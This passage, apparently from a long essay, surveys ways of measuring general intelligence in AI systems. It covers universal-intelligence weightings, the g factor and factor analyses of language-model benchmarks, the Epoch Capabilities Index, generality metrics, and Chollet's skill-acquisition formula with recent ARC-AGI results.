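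But the weights depend on 2^(−K), so adding c bits to the complexity divides the weight by 2^c. In the example of X and Y, no complexity changed by more than 5 bits, yet the first environment went from having 32 times the third's weight to having 1/32 of it, which changed their ratio by a factor of 1,024. A difference of 100 bits, which would be small for a translator between real programming languages, could multiply a weight by about 10^30.

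The theorem is much more useful for prediction. Suppose a program uses the same weights to predict a sequence of bits that follows some computable rule. The number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds only a fixed number to this limit, which hardly matters for a long enough sequence. The program sees every bit, even those it predicted wrongly, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it does and may never get the evidence that would correct a bad prior. The weights in Υ never adjust to evidence, because the tester fixes them before the agent starts acting.

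### Choosing the weights deliberately

Requiring a natural reference machine would not fully answer Leike and Hutter. A tester could require, for example, that short programs translate between the reference machine and some standard machine in both directions, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement would also allow some bad machines. With a dogmatic prior of the kind above and a tolerance of 0.001, the bad machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The translator in the other direction needs to contain little more than descriptions of the standard machine, the tolerance and the dogma, and a dogma such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines by averaging over how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the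 average he needed does not exist.

Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The maximum makes the set finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink with complexity, and longer programs could count for more. Hibbard thinks this might be reasonable because the programs are questions for the agent rather than answers, and longer ones are generally harder. He wants numerical operations because they make the environments more like the physical world, where our intuitions about intelligence come from.

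In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the weighting of goals part of the definition of intelligence. He defines an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* as its expected performance relative to one probability distribution over environments and another over goals, measured over the time each goal naturally takes. A variant also adjusts for the computation the agent uses. A tester can base these distributions on the actual world instead of on a reference machine.

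I think this is the best of the replies, because it stops pretending that the mathematics will choose the weights.

Facts about the world could roughly settle the weights of the environments once the tester has decided whose surroundings to sample. The tester has to choose because an accountant and a deep-sea fish meet very different problems. It is harder to see how facts could settle the weights of the goals. Weighting each goal by the number of creatures that pursue it would favor the goals of very small animals over all others combined. A score relative to stated weights can still be useful, just as a car's fuel economy on a standard driving cycle is useful to people whose driving roughly matches that cycle.

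### Bennett's alternative

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem is more fundamental than a poor choice of weights. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that it makes no sense to ask how intelligent a piece of software is by itself, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett calls the mistake of judging software apart from its hardware *computational dualism*, after Descartes's idea of a mind separate from its body. On his view, Leike and Hutter's results are what we should expect if we treat an agent as a disembodied program.

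Bennett instead describes the whole system as part of its environment. A body or a computer can register and bring about only a limited range of facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and intelligence is the ability to work out the general rule from few examples. He proposes choosing the *weakest* rule that fits, the one compatible with the most possible situations. Suppose a dog has only ever fetched red balls for its owner. "A red ball ends up in her hand" and "a ball ends up in her hand" both fit every example, but the second is weaker because it also covers blue balls.

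The weaker rule here is also shorter, but Bennett says it need not be. A language might have one word for "red ball in her hand" and need a long phrase for "ball in her hand". In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett proves that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every rule has an equally short form, so a learner cannot use simplicity to choose between rules. He also reports that in earlier experiments, choosing weak rules instead of simple ones improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

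This is a good reason to doubt that short descriptions are what matters, but it does not remove the need to weight tasks. To prove that weakness is the best guide, Bennett assumes that all tasks in a given vocabulary are equally likely, on the grounds that the environment favours no goal over another. Equal likelihood is also a weighting, and a different vocabulary would divide the world into different tasks. Equal weights produced a tie for Wolpert and Macready but favour one learner here because Bennett averages over a different set of tasks, in which weaker rules are correct more often. His ranking therefore depends on how he defines and counts tasks.

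### Are people generally intelligent?

The no-free-lunch theorems recently came up in a public argument about human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and today's large AI models come close to being such systems.

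LeCun and his co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and left them unaware of what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, in their view, seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and ordinary computers beat him easily. They reply to Hassabis that people, with finite memory and time, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of intelligence that covers everything computable. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments.

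The theorem does not support that last step. Under the theorem, all algorithms tie when every problem has equal weight, but Legg and Hutter's weights are extremely unequal, and some policies score far better than others. A measure can also be useful even if nothing scores close to the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues argue separately that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others, but they accept elsewhere that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a common structure.

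The theorem also does not show that people are unusually specialised. When performance is averaged equally over all possible problems, no system does better than random guessing, so a person is exactly as general as a thermostat by this measure. The theorem does support the weaker claim that a system can do better on some problems only by being suited to them, which Hassabis had already conceded.

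Hassabis is right that being able to learn many things is different from scoring well across all computable environments. The theorem does not apply to his version of generality, but mainly because that version allows unlimited data. The theorem for learning concerns cases the learner has not seen, and with enough data a system could memorise every case in a finite problem. Allowing unlimited data also makes his criterion a poor measure, because a slow learner and a fast one could both meet it, and it could not be used to tell which was more intelligent.

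Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Deciding whether a system has surpassed people at every human task doesn't require weighting the tasks, but comparing two systems that fall short usually does, because each may learn some tasks faster than the other.

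Goals could be weighted by usefulness, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible ways to define it. They leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The choice still affects the measurement, because a system that quickly learns profitable tasks may be slow to learn the ones a society cares about most.

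## Inferring general ability from correlations between tests

Goldfeder and colleagues left the choice of goals to others. Psychologists have long used a method that instead uses test scores to decide how much weight each test gets. If people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, the tests may be measuring something in common, and a tester can give more weight to the ones that measure it best.

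### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He gave a correlation of 0.83 between classics and French, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. English and mathematics correlated at 0.64, and even the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated with classics at 0.66. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in almost every large set of mental tests, a pattern they call the *positive manifold*.

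Spearman explained the correlations between tests by proposing that every test draws on one general ability and on an ability specific to that test. The *g factor* is the statistical factor that accounts for these correlations.

Suppose a tester gives four tests to a large group of people and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. To extract a factor, the tester rescales each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. All the correlations are equal, so each test gets a weight of one half. The variance of the sum is then (4 + 12 × 0.5) / 4 = 2.5, where the 12 counts each pair of tests twice. This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 2.5 / 4 = 62.5% of the total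 variance. It would account for only 25% if the tests were uncorrelated.

Factor analysis is closer to Spearman's theory because it sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test. In the example, each test correlates with the common factor at √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. So the same data give 62.5% or 50% depending on the method. The 62.5% figure also depends on the number of tests. It would be 55% for ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

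The measurement still depends on goals. If the tester reversed the scoring of all four tests, so that wrong answers earned points, every correlation would still be 0.5 and the component would still account for 62.5% of the variance. Because the correlations are the same either way, the tester can only tell which end of the scale is the intelligent one from the answer keys, which someone had to write.

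### Whether the choice of tests matters

Spearman claimed that any test can be used to estimate a person's g, provided that it correlates highly enough with g. He called this principle the *indifference of the indicator*. If he was right, a tester doesn't need to justify choosing one set of tasks over another, because any sufficiently varied set will yield the same factor.

In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether different batteries of tests yield the same general factor, g. They extracted a g factor from each of three batteries taken by 436 adults, and the correlations between these factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In 2008, Johnson and other colleagues did the same with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Most of the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar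 reasoning tasks.

This is strong evidence that broad batteries yield nearly the same general factor, g, and the exception suggests that a battery needs some variety. But all these batteries were designed for people by psychologists, who tend to keep tests that correlate with other tests. The studies cannot show that g would be the same with tasks from outside that tradition or with nonhuman subjects.

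### The same correlations without a general ability

The agreement between batteries also doesn't show that a general ability exists. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson described a model that produces the same pattern without one. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, so that someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two tests is about 250 and the variance of each is 500, so the expected correlation is 250 / 500 = 0.5. Four such tests should give a first component with about 62.5% of the variance, as in the earlier example.

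Thomson's model can also explain Johnson's results. The average of many such tests comes close to the total of all 1,000 elements, whichever tests the tester picks. Two large batteries would therefore give almost the same g factor, even though that factor represents only the total of the elements.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what unfamiliar words mean. In a simple version of the model, each ability eventually reaches the level it would have reached alone, plus a fraction of every other ability's level. With four abilities, a fraction of about 16% is enough to make every pair correlate at 0.5.

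Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory*, from 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, but not his assumption that each test samples them at random. Tests with very different content all require a few executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. Weak executive processes limit performance on all the tests, however strong the specific processes are. On this theory, g summarises the overlap and is not an ability that causes it.

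These theories can all explain the same correlations from a single round of testing, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Following people over time can help. Mutualism predicts that people with better vocabularies will later gain more in reasoning, and that people who reason better will later gain more in vocabulary. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found both effects in 2017 among people aged 14 to 25 tested about 18 months apart, though they studied only two abilities. A theory of fixed general ability would not predict these effects. Process overlap theory predicts that tests which demand more working memory will be more closely related to g, even if their content has little in common. Thomson's theory of random elements gives no reason to expect this. The best evidence for Spearman's view would be a single property of the brain that causes differences in scores on every test,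 but researchers have not agreed on one.

### A factor describes a population

Whichever theory is right, g describes differences between the members of a population. A single machine's scores on four tests provide no correlations between the tests, and therefore no g factor. If everyone in a group had the same general ability, g would account for none of the differences between their test scores, however high that ability was.

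The factor can also change with the population tested. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among current AI models. We then add an equal number of older models that score two standard deviations lower on both tests but otherwise have the same distribution of scores. The correlation across the combined population is 0.5, though no model has changed. Something similar may happen with people. Spearman reported that mental tests correlate more strongly among less able people, as process overlap theory would predict, but later researchers have disputed his finding.

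A tester can still score a newcomer using weights from an existing population, which is how an individual gets an IQ. This assumes that the tests are related in the same way in the newcomer as in that population, which is reasonable for another person from the population but much less so for a machine. Researchers can instead extract a new factor from any large enough population, including a collection of machines.

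### Factor studies of language models

There are now enough language models to treat as a population. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance between models. The models differed in more than overall strength. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' instructions, was correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50).

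Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models do not have one monolithic capability. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which they expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors. The three factors were positively correlated, so there could still be a more general factor above them. A single factor extracted from those three correlations is almost the same as comprehension, the factor most closely related to model size. With 29 models, however, the correlations are too uncertain for us to conclude much from them.

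*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) summarises a larger study that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published in 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They called this factor Artificial General Ability, though in their paper's title they ask whether such results indicate general intelligence or only achievement. Psychologists distinguish people's ability to solve new problems from the knowledge they acquire through study, and a benchmark score can reflect either.

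More recent work has found an even larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten widely used benchmarks across 156 models. Every benchmark was closely related to this factor (loadings above 0.76). *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the first principal component of eight tests in Danish also explained 75% of the variance.

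Burnell's team may have found three factors partly because of the tasks they chose. Three of the tasks measured how well a model predicts the next word in ordinary text, and these were the tasks most closely related to the language modelling factor. Leaderboards of finished assistants rarely include such tasks. If the choice of tasks did affect the result, then it matters which tests are used for language models, since leaving out one kind can remove a factor.

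*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapted three tests that psychologists use with people. Across ten models, the average of the three correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average when the models saw the puzzles as images. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another visual puzzle benchmark. Only six models had results on both puzzle tests, so more data is needed to confirm that the two measure a shared ability and that this ability is separate from what the standard benchmarks measure. Still, standard benchmarks may correlate with one another partly because they leave out such tasks.

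The same study gives a reason to doubt that the factor in machines is the same as the one in humans. In a test of spatial memory, people had trouble remembering what they had already searched, while the language models had trouble using the search history, which they were given in full. Across the study's tasks, only two of the ten models tended to have trouble with the same things as people.

### Scale and shared training data

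Language models vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. This variation could create a common factor in test scores, just as mixing old and new models in one population could. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that within each family of related models, the principal components of benchmark scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

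Kearns tested how much of the correlation between tasks could be explained by model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks that range from formal logic to detecting sarcasm. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's number of parameters would predict. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains unexplained.

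Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In his preferred model, which includes size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But that model also rescales the scores, stretching differences near a perfect score and near the level of guessing. When he rescaled the scores without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The drop from 72% therefore seems to come mainly from the rescaling, which suggests that the scale used for the scores can affect how general the factor looks.

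Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation. Developers train most language models to predict text, much of it from the same public websites. A model that has learnt more from this text should do better at history, arithmetic and spotting sarcasm. If the text includes benchmark questions and answers, the model may also memorise them, which would raise several scores together. As in Thomson's model, each benchmark would draw on part of a common stock of learnt patterns, but a longer training run strengthens many of these patterns at once.

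None of these studies separates the effect of the data from the effect of scale. Researchers could train models of the same size on different selections of text and see which scores fell together. The same kind of experiment could test mutualism, for example by adding mathematics to the training data and checking whether reasoning about other subjects improved. This would be much easier than with people, since a child's upbringing can't be repeated under different conditions.

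Even if scale turns out to cause most of the common factor, the factor could still be an ability, since scale could be what makes models differ in that ability. Brain size is also related to human intelligence. But a factor that mainly tracked size would be of little help in comparing two models of the same size.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, and developers then move on to harder ones. The original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now covers 41 benchmarks.

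The method comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that make the observed scores likely. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect those tests.

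The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because the slopes can be adjusted to match. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that one model is 10% more capable than another.

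The formula gives each model a single capability number, so the index assumes a general factor and is not independent evidence for one. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but defend it as the simplest version worth trying. The index worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Its capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% of that variation, though a few did better than the index on small samples.

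The prediction errors suggest that companies specialise to some extent, which a single number cannot show. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Like an IQ test, the index can score a new system from its results on a few benchmarks, once the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are known. But the difficulties come from the results of AI models already in the data, and they may be wrong for a different kind of system. Many tasks that people find trivial are hard for AI models, and vice versa, so a single ranking of difficulty is unlikely to suit both.

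### Scoring a system without a population

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the anytime test, and several colleagues published a *generality metric* that doesn't require results from a population of test-takers. The tester assigns a difficulty to every task and plots the proportion of tasks the system solves at each difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's capability. A system scores higher for generality the more its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks.

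Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with tasks distributed evenly. One system solves every task up to 5 and nothing harder, another solves half the tasks at every level, and a third solves only the tasks above 5. All three have a capability of 5. Generality is 1 divided by the *spread*, which is the square root of C × (2H − C), where C is the capability and H is the average difficulty of the tasks solved.

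| Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| All above 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

The generality metric matches the intuition that a general system shouldn't fail at easy things. In one comparison, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions could continue some very difficult series of letters but failed on simpler series with other patterns. They were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. The metric can also differ from g. Among 496 people who solved mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general.

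The tester still has to choose the tasks and decide how difficult each one is. When the team scored 419 programs for classifying flowers, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program was the most general. A tester can define difficulty by how many other systems fail a task, but the result then depends on the population of systems again. Difficulty can also be defined by the length and running time of a program that solves the task, but these again depend on the reference machine.

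Hendrycks and colleagues also score each system separately, but their AGI score uses a fixed list of abilities. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, under broad ones, such as long-term memory. Calculating the score therefore doesn't require a population of machines, but the score depends on how abilities vary in people.

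Those divisions may not suit machines. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac first tried to fit factors from the same theory to their 591 models and could not get an acceptable fit. The AGI score could still fairly measure whether a machine matches an educated adult, as its designers intended, but it would be less suitable for finding out how a machine's own abilities are organised.

The two measures also treat failures differently. A system that fails every task in one broad ability loses 10 points of its AGI score, whether those tasks are easy or hard. On the generality metric, failing easy tasks lowers a system's score more than failing hard ones, for a given capability. GPT-5's results show why either measure might be better than relying on the indifference of the indicator. It got all 10 points for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, so a tester's estimate of its general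 ability would have depended on which of the two they used as the indicator.

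## Testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

GPT-5's 10 points for mathematics don't show whether it reasons from a few principles or saw so many similar problems in training that it had little left to work out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this his main objection to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle anything else.

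Skill is a better guide with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learnt it, using abilities that would help them to learn other things too. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers, in which case the intelligence was theirs. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and what it experienced along the way. (Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks is similar.)

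### Chollet's formula

Somewhat simplified, a system's score on one task is

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

where P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty. The tester sets θ, the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω, the value of solving it. Chollet defines P, E and GD using Kolmogorov complexity, and each is relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

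Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system already contains before training. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts, so if a system has memorised an encyclopaedia, its score barely drops when the task is folding shirts.

Experience is the relevant information in each training step that the system hasn't yet absorbed. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 of 100 examples, the other 90 add nothing to its experience. A slow learner that needs all 100 has all of them counted against it.

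Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing if we start from the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, so the rule "everything above zero is true" fits both. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, however, a system that only ever produced the simplest program to fit its training could do well only on tasks with a generalisation difficulty of zero, which add nothing to its intelligence score.

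The version of generalisation difficulty in the formula also accounts for what the system knew at the start. The overall score averages over all tasks in a chosen scope and over the different courses of training the system might go through. Training that ends below the required skill scores zero, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

Suppose two household robots learn to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and to fold unfamiliar clothes. Both always reach the required skill. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the values and skill thresholds are all 1.

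| Task | Robot | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Coffee | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clothes | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clothes | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B learns to make coffee with a fifth of the experience A needs, but A scores five times as high because B's designers had already built in most of the solution. This prior knowledge lowers B's score twice, since it adds to the priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty. A robot built with complete knowledge of how to make coffee would score zero. That makes sense for a measure of learning, though many people would hesitate to call the robot unintelligent.

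Each robot averages 0.35 across both tasks, so which one is more intelligent depends on how much the tester values each task. A leads by 0.60 to 0.40 if coffee is worth twice as much as clothes, and B leads by 0.65 to 0.45 if the values are reversed. The skill threshold can matter just as much. If the tester raised the standard for folding clothes to a level that only A could reach, B would score zero on that task and its average would fall to 0.05.

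Chollet calls the skill threshold subjective, and says that the values assigned to tasks define the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would assign high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. Chollet also assumes that the system is trying to perform well, and does not model why it would.

Nobody can compute the formula, for the same reason nobody can compute universal intelligence. The choice of reference machine should matter less here than it does for universal intelligence, at least when the solutions are long, because program lengths appear in ratios instead of exponents. Adding 100 bits to a 10,000-bit program hardly changes a ratio. Evaluators exercise most of their discretion in choosing the tasks and assigning their values.

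### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet couldn't measure priors and experience directly, so he designed a test that tries to hold them constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle typically shows about three pairs of grids, one grid before a transformation and one after, and the test-taker has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet specifies this knowledge because a fair comparison requires test-takers to start from similar assumptions. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that nothing can learn from data without some assumptions.

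Developers may have found a way to train models for such tests anyway. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC's own files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but doesn't show how much the data helped. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

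### Working out the goal in ARC-AGI-3

The examples in those puzzles show the test-taker what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3 provides no examples, so a player has to work out the win condition, what the controls do and which objects matter. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also kept the games' informal names secret, because a name might give away the goal. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

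A player who does well soon discovers the goal. Models aren't shown their score, but OpenAI notes that they are shown which level they are on, so reaching level 2 confirms that they have just done something right. The first level is deliberately easy, and random moves occasionally complete it. Later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, so only about one level in seven introduces a new game.

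The scoring gives those introductions little weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. A player who matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A player who never discovers the goal scores almost nothing, but most of the points are for pursuing it efficiently after discovering it.

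ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game could qualify for the benchmark if just two of the ten people who tried it finished. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level comes from a fairly efficient player among those who completed it, so matching the baseline on every level is much harder than playing as well as a typical person.

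### Results from March to September 2026

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score at the March release as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported the original results, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. Between the two reports, the foundation replaced its human baseline, the second-best player, with a less demanding one and allowed some credit for beating it. The easier baseline probably doesn't fully explain the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Every model scored so close to zero that the order meant little.

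Scores with the standard harness then rose quickly, from 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's, compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored using OpenAI's memory features. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

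OpenAI says the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts of that record, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. When the harness instead kept its reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. For Astra, memory seems to have mattered more than deliberation. ARC Prize reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using OpenAI's memory features.

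In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and cost. One harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's formula, a harness like that adds priors, because people have put their own understanding of certain games into it. Memory settings add no knowledge of the games, and human players could remember their own thoughts between moves. The 99.9% is therefore arguably the better figure for comparing Astra with people, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

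Neither figure accounts for what Astra learnt before the test. ARC-AGI-3 roughly measures experience within a game by counting moves, but it doesn't measure priors and relies on the private games being unfamiliar. This is harder to ensure once the format is public, as it was when Anthropic developed Opus 5. The Decoder reports that on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

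ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even on games that machines could finish. It considers Astra's result a major advance but does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

### Exploring before knowing the test

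*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions. But a player who ignored the hidden win condition and arranged the tiles into a symmetrical pattern would score zero, however difficult the pattern was to make. The test measures the useful ability to work out what the designers wanted, but their goal still determines the score.

WorldTest, which Archana Warrier and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates exploration from scoring. The system first explores an environment with no reward and no goal to discover, without knowing what the test will be. It then takes the test in a related but different environment. This should favour a system that has learnt how the environment works over one that has learnt how to win.

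Warrier and colleagues used this approach to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. Depending on the task, the test-taker must predict hidden parts of a sequence, plan a series of actions, or recognise that the rules of the world have changed. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading AI models tested. Giving the models more computation helped in some worlds but not in others. These models predate the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

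WorldTest lets a system explore without a goal, but then scores it on whether its predictions are right and its plans reach a required state. A system might learn a great deal about a world and still score badly because none of the tasks tested what it had learned. The designers could add more kinds of task, but they would still be deciding which knowledge counts. Scoring the exploration itself, for example by how much a system learns to predict or control, requires a different kind of measure.

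### Does broad performance show general intelligence?

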